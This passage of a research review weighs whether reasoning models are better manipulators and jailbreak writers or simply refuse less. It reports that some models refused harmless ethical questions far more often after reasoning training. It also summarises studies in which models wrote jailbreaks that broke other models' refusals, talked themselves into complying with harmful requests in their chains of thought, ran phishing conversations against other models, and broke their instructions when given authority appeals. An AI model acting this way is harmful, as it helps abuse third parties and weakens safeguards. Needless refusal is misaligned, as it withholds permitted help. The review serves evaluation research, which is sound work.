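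Later evidence is mixed. *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports on research from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford suggesting that advanced reasoning models may be easier to jailbreak than people had thought. But Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that reasoning models mostly did better when pressed over several turns.

gpt-oss-20b's results as a listener fall somewhere between these. It was by far the hardest model to sway about sarcasm, but it only tied with Qwen2.5 72B on common sense, and on positive and negative statements it gave way more often than Qwen did. If reasoning gave a target general protection, the one reasoning model should have been the most resistant on all three tasks.

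### Different targets have different weaknesses

The tutor test also shows why a single score for a target can mislead. Every model resisted the far-fetched pretexts, such as rewards and games, but the most effective message, a calm, matter-of-fact appeal to authority, fooled all but one.

The two best tutors failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority and to sympathy, but it was more likely to accept a claim that its rules had changed during the conversation. o3 treated such claims as ordinary user messages and ignored them, but it sometimes accepted authority or a good cause as a reason to break its instructions. Which model seems stronger to an attacker therefore depends on which of these arguments the attacker uses.

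The scores of OpenAI's models also depended on whether the set-up included a developer message, an extra layer of instructions from whoever builds the product. When OpenAI included one, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3 scored above 0.98. The same model can therefore be a much harder target in one product than in another, with no change to its capability or reasoning.

Because of these differences, an attacker that could tell from a few replies which kind of argument its target tends to accept would do better than one that repeats whatever works best on average. General benchmarks don't measure that ability, and o1-preview and o3 showed little of it against the scripted target in the hidden condition of MindGames.

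## How much of the gain could come from weaker refusals?

Weaker refusals could account for much of a reasoning model's apparent advantage as a manipulator, especially in long conversations, but probably not all of it. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored attempts and skill separately. DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 both attacked in every conversation, but R1 scored higher on skill. The effect of reasoning training on refusals also varies. Several small open models complied with most harmful requests after it, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which learned to reason about safety rules, refused far more than R1 did.

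### Small differences in willingness add up over ten turns

The success rate that a study measures is the product of willingness and skill:

measured success = P(attacker keeps playing its part) × P(success if it does)

Suppose an attacker must stay in its role for ten turns, and succeeds half the time when it does. If it has a 95% chance of staying in role at each turn, it lasts all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so its measured success rate is about 30%. If the chance per turn is 99%, it lasts all ten about 90% of the time, and its measured success rate is about 45%. The more willing attacker's measured success rate is 50% higher, although it is no better at persuasion.

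In a one-turn test, the same two attackers would score 47.5% and 49.5%, a difference few studies could detect. Over twenty turns, they would score 18% and 41%. An advantage that grows with the length of the conversation might therefore come from giving up less often rather than from better planning.

The example exaggerates the effect somewhat because it assumes that an attacker can succeed only at the end. An attacker that quits at turn eight may already have succeeded. If the attacker has the same small chance of succeeding at every turn, for a total of 50% over ten turns, the measured rates become 39% and 48%. Real refusals also aren't independent from turn to turn. A model that has complied for five turns may be more likely to continue, or it may recognise what it has done and stop, as R1 sometimes did in the jailbreak study.

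Fewer refusals can explain only a limited gain. If an attacker already plays its part in 80% of conversations and its skill stays the same, never refusing can raise its measured success by at most a quarter, so any larger gain must have another cause. Researchers need the weaker attacker's refusal rate to calculate this limit, but studies often leave it out. OpenAI, for example, didn't report it for GPT-4o in MakeMePay.

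### Training on mathematics and code can weaken refusals

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared open reasoning models with the safety-trained models that developers had built them from. They sent each model 313 undisguised harmful requests. A judge model rated the final answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5, and the researchers set a low threshold of 2 for compliance. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning versions with 60% to 95%.

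The increase appeared in several model families, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and both in models trained on worked examples and in models trained by reinforcement learning. One model was trained on only about 1,000 worked problems in science, mathematics and puzzles.

When Yong and Bach asked the models to label the requests as safe or unsafe, the labels were still correct 95% to 99% of the time. But in their chain of thought, the models often justified helping, for instance by assuming that the user had a harmless purpose. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found it in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model complied, so much of the increase has some other cause.

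They also tested whether these sentences affected the model or merely accompanied a decision it had already made. In 102 cases, they stopped one model at such a sentence and had it write a different one. A measure of compliance, taken from the model's internal activity, rose by 3.1 after the original sentence and fell by 0.2 after the replacement. A measure of how harmful the request seemed to the model fell by 2.9 after the original and barely changed after the replacement. So the sentences seem to have pushed the model towards complying.

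When the researchers added only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to one model's training, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did just as well in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained some self-jailbreaking in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals. Two developers could give their models equally good reasoning training and still produce very different attackers if only one included safety examples.

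*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result also depends on how a model learns to reason. The paper compares reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with matching ordinary versions. The reasoning models had learned from worked examples, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's answers. The distilled models handled 20% of adversarial prompts safely, compared with 80% for their ordinary versions. The table shows how often models refused two other kinds of question.

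| Type of question | Ordinary versions | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions about right and wrong | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Questions about events after the training data ends | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

All three kinds of training made models refuse harmless ethical questions more often. When asked about recent events, where declining to answer is sensible, models trained on worked examples refused far more often and the others refused less often. The distilled models refused harmless ethical questions about 60 times as often as the ordinary versions, yet they resisted far fewer harmful prompts, so neither "more willing" nor "less willing" describes the change well.

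Kini and colleagues summarise their results as a decline on all six of their measures, including safety, bias and privacy. But in their summary chart, they took the safety score from distilled models, the bias score from reinforcement learning and the privacy score from worked examples. No single kind of training produced all of those declines, and the distilled models leaked less private information than the ordinary versions. They also tested no models as large as those in most of the manipulation studies.

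### R1 gave mixed results, and o3-mini refused far more

Many experiments in this field use R1 as the attacker, so its refusals matter more than those of small models. Zhou and colleagues gave R1, V3 and o3-mini three sets of harmful tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's behaviour, adds a fourth comparison. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated safe.

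| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break company policies or government rules (5,694) | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks (377) | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code (500) | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Harmful requests from the HarmBench collection (200) | 82.0% | 70.0% | not tested |

R1 was safer than V3 on the largest and broadest test, and less safe on the other three. On HarmBench, R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3. The percentages for each category imply that half of these concerned chemical and biological weapons or drugs, a category in which R1 gave harmful answers to 13 of 28 requests and V3 to one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek itself rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o in May 2024.

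Disguised requests give no clearer answer. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) tested 35 kinds of attack on three pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The reasoning model R1 was slightly more resistant than V3 overall (34.9% of attacks succeeded, against 39.1%), but one automated attack succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1 and only 3.7% against V3. In the Llama pair, the reasoning model resisted that same attack better. The pairs also differ in more than reasoning. For example, the Llama reasoning model has 49 billion parameters and its partner has 70 billion.

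o3-mini is the clearest example of a reasoning model that refuses a lot. It was the safest model on all three of the tests it took, by a wide margin. It also refused 7.2% of a set of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 4% for R1 and 2% for V3. This fits OpenAI's use of deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) and that teaches models to reason through the relevant safety policy before they answer.

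Zhou and colleagues didn't test a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, so their results can't show how much of o3-mini's caution comes from reasoning. OpenAI may simply have put more work into safety than DeepSeek did. But Zhou and colleagues' results and the effect of Yong and Bach's 50 examples together suggest that a model's refusals depend more on what it learns to reason about than on whether it reasons.

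### Agreeing to manipulate someone is a separate decision

These tests measure whether a model gives harmful help to the person asking. An attacker has to agree to influence a third party, and a model can refuse one and accept the other. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o often argued for harmful acts that it refused to help with directly. So even a large drop in refusals after reasoning training doesn't show how much more often a model would agree to play a con artist. The content of many manipulation tests is also harmless, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still try to persuade another model to give it ten dollars.

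Kowal and colleagues measured willingness to manipulate directly, using 600 topics in six groups that range from harmless opinions to plainly harmful acts. The model under test talks to a simulated person who starts out strongly opposed to the claim. Another model then reads the conversation and decides whether the latest message tries to persuade, and a separate check looks for refusals. Messages that neither refuse nor persuade go into a third category. Without it, a model that quietly avoids the task would look like an unskilled persuader.

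The same group later ran the test on newer models at different reasoning settings in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of plainly harmful topics with reasoning set to low, but on only about 25% with it set to high. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts at either setting. Each model's weights stay the same across settings, so this isolates the effect of reasoning much better than comparing R1 with V3.

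More reasoning made Gemini less willing to attempt manipulation. If it succeeded in half of its attempts at both reasoning settings, its measured success would fall from 45% to 12.5%. Even if the extra reasoning made every attempt succeed, its measured success would be only 25%. Researchers who recorded only successes would therefore conclude that reasoning makes Gemini a worse manipulator, regardless of any change in its skill.

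The exact rates depend on the instructions. When the researchers removed two sentences, one about a research study and one urging the model to try hard, Gemini's rate was 75%. Rates also rose and fell from one release of Gemini Pro to the next, with no overall trend, so they may reflect one version's safety training more than reasoning.

In its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google also measured attempts and effects separately. The model tried to manipulate more often than earlier ones, but Google saw no evidence that the manipulation worked better. Kowal and colleagues argue that the model probably had become more effective, because the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average. They may be right, but some of the margins of error covered nearly the whole chart, so the data are also compatible with no change.

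Scoring skill only on the tasks a model accepts can make comparisons between models unfair. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) describes a test of eight models that first counts refusals and then scores unethical tactics only on the tasks each model accepted. A cautious model may accept only the mildest tasks, where it has less reason to use such tactics, so its score wouldn't be comparable with that of a model that accepted everything. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models accepted.

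Training a model to persuade can also change how willing it is to do so. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on factual arguments about harmless topics, after removing 280 deceptive ones. The model then began to argue for harmful claims without being told to persuade. The small models that became much better persuaders through reinforcement learning may also have become more willing to persuade, and their studies mostly report only the combined effect of skill and willingness.

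### Willing reasoning models still attack better

Another way to separate skill from willingness is to compare only attackers that have agreed to attack. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most capable models usually refused at first to help jailbreak another model. But a human tester could persuade them to help, and what worked on one model also worked on the others. Some attackers later refused to continue. The researchers conclude that developers guard less well against requests to jailbreak other models than against direct requests for harmful content.

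Once they had agreed to take part, the reasoning models were strong attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got GPT-4o to comply with 97.5% of a standard set of harmful requests. o3 did best against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant targets, with 60.5%. These rates allow repeated attempts. Reasoning models also learned faster from failed attempts.

All the attackers, reasoning or not, had a separate stage for planning, so lack of room to plan can't explain the difference. When the researchers supplied strategies written by human experts, the non-reasoning models became strong attackers too. That suggests the reasoning models were better at devising a strategy, while both kinds could carry one out. But the reasoning models were mostly newer and generally more capable, so the study can't show that reasoning training gave them the advantage.

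Zhou and colleagues' phishing test allows a closer comparison. In phishing, someone poses as a trustworthy contact to get secrets or to have harmful software installed. Each attacking model held 200 conversations with another model playing the victim. The researchers recorded whether the attacker attacked at any point, and Llama 3.3 graded its persuasion, rapport-building and argument from 0 to 5.

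| Attacker | Conversations with an attack | Average skill | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 1.61 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from R1 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 2.17 | 2.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 2.89 | 3.78 |
| o3-mini | 5% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Llama 3.3 attacked in 96% of its conversations, so eliminating refusals could have raised its average score by only about 4%. The version that had learned to reason from R1 scored 22% higher. V3 never refused, and R1 still scored 33% higher than V3. Fewer outright refusals therefore explain very little of the difference in either pair. This also supports using V3 as the non-reasoning control in the jailbreak study, since V3 seems willing to act as an attacker.

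o3-mini illustrates the opposite mistake. Its average of 0.15 makes it look hopeless at phishing, but it attacked in only about ten of its 200 conversations. If the others all scored zero, those ten averaged about 3.0, slightly more than R1. Ten conversations are too few to rank it, and Zhou and colleagues rightly say that its score isn't comparable. But nobody should conclude from 0.15 that o3-mini lacks the skill.

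The test doesn't rule out differences in willingness. A conversation counts as an attack if the model attacked in any turn, so V3 could have stopped attacking earlier than R1 without affecting the figure. Llama 3.3 graded the messages for skill, and it may give higher grades to longer or more polished ones. The grades also don't measure how often the victim was fooled.

### The evidence behind R1's reputation as a jailbreak writer

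In an April 2025 talk, *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, Siva Reddy said that R1 was extremely susceptible to harmful requests and also excelled at writing jailbreaks for other models. The evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a paper by Reddy's research group. If both claims are true, they fit what one would expect if weaker refusals made R1 a good attacker.

The researchers showed R1 four existing jailbreaks as examples and had it rewrite the HarmBench requests. They then sent both the original requests and R1's versions to four models. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

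| Target | Original request | R1's version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |

R1's versions worked, even on Gemma, which had refused almost everything. But only R1 wrote any. V3 might have done just as well with the same four examples, so the experiment can't show that reasoning helped. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* nevertheless credits the result to R1's reasoning abilities.

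R1 answered more of the original requests than the other models did, but all four models gave in at similar rates once R1 had processed the requests, so R1 was not consistently an easier target. Reddy suggests that R1 is less safe because it had only reinforcement learning for reasoning, whereas V3 had also learned from human preferences. But DeepSeek says R1's training included a final round for helpfulness and harmlessness.

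### An experiment that could separate the causes

A researcher could separate these explanations by testing one model as the attacker with thinking on and off, both with its refusals intact and in a version without them.

A test would need to keep all messages about the same length and use several target models, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. A rater who didn't know whether the attacker's reasoning was turned on would mark, for each turn, whether the attacker was still trying to manipulate the target. A separate rule would decide whether it had succeeded.

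The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look under four explanations. With thinking off, the attacker attempts the manipulation in 60% of conversations and succeeds in half of those. The version without refusals always attempts it.

| Effect of thinking | Refusals intact, off | Refusals intact, on | No refusals, off | No refusals, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill rises from 50% to 75% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 75% |
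| Willingness rises from 60% to 90% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Skill rises to 75%, willingness falls to 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Only longer messages, which the test prevents | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

With refusals intact, a gain in skill and a gain in willingness produce the same measured success rates, 30% and 45%. The rates differ only in the version without refusals. The third row shows how thinking could make a model much better at manipulation while its measured success stayed at 30%. Gemini 3 Pro might be such a case, because it made far fewer attempts when it reasoned more.

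The experiment would need only about 160 independent conversations in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 45%, although it would need more if topics and targets were repeated. The researcher would also have to check that the version without refusals was otherwise as capable as the original. To study reasoning training as well as thinking at run time, the researcher could repeat the experiment with two models built from the same base, only one of which had reasoning training.

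Existing studies cover parts of this design. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking on and off with refusals intact, but their attackers sent only one message, and they didn't score attempts separately. The 2026 test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also left refusals intact and recorded only attempts. OpenAI ran o3-mini on MakeMePay with and without safety training, always with reasoning on. The released, safety-trained version got money less often, which is consistent with OpenAI's warning that refusals can lower these scores.

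Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals, but none of those attackers was a reasoning model. The attackers in Kritz and colleagues' study and most of those in the phishing test were willing to attack, which is close to having no refusals. But these studies compared different models. The most direct way to measure the effect of thinking on skill would be to test the same attacker, with its refusals removed, over several turns with thinking on and off. Nobody seems to have done this.
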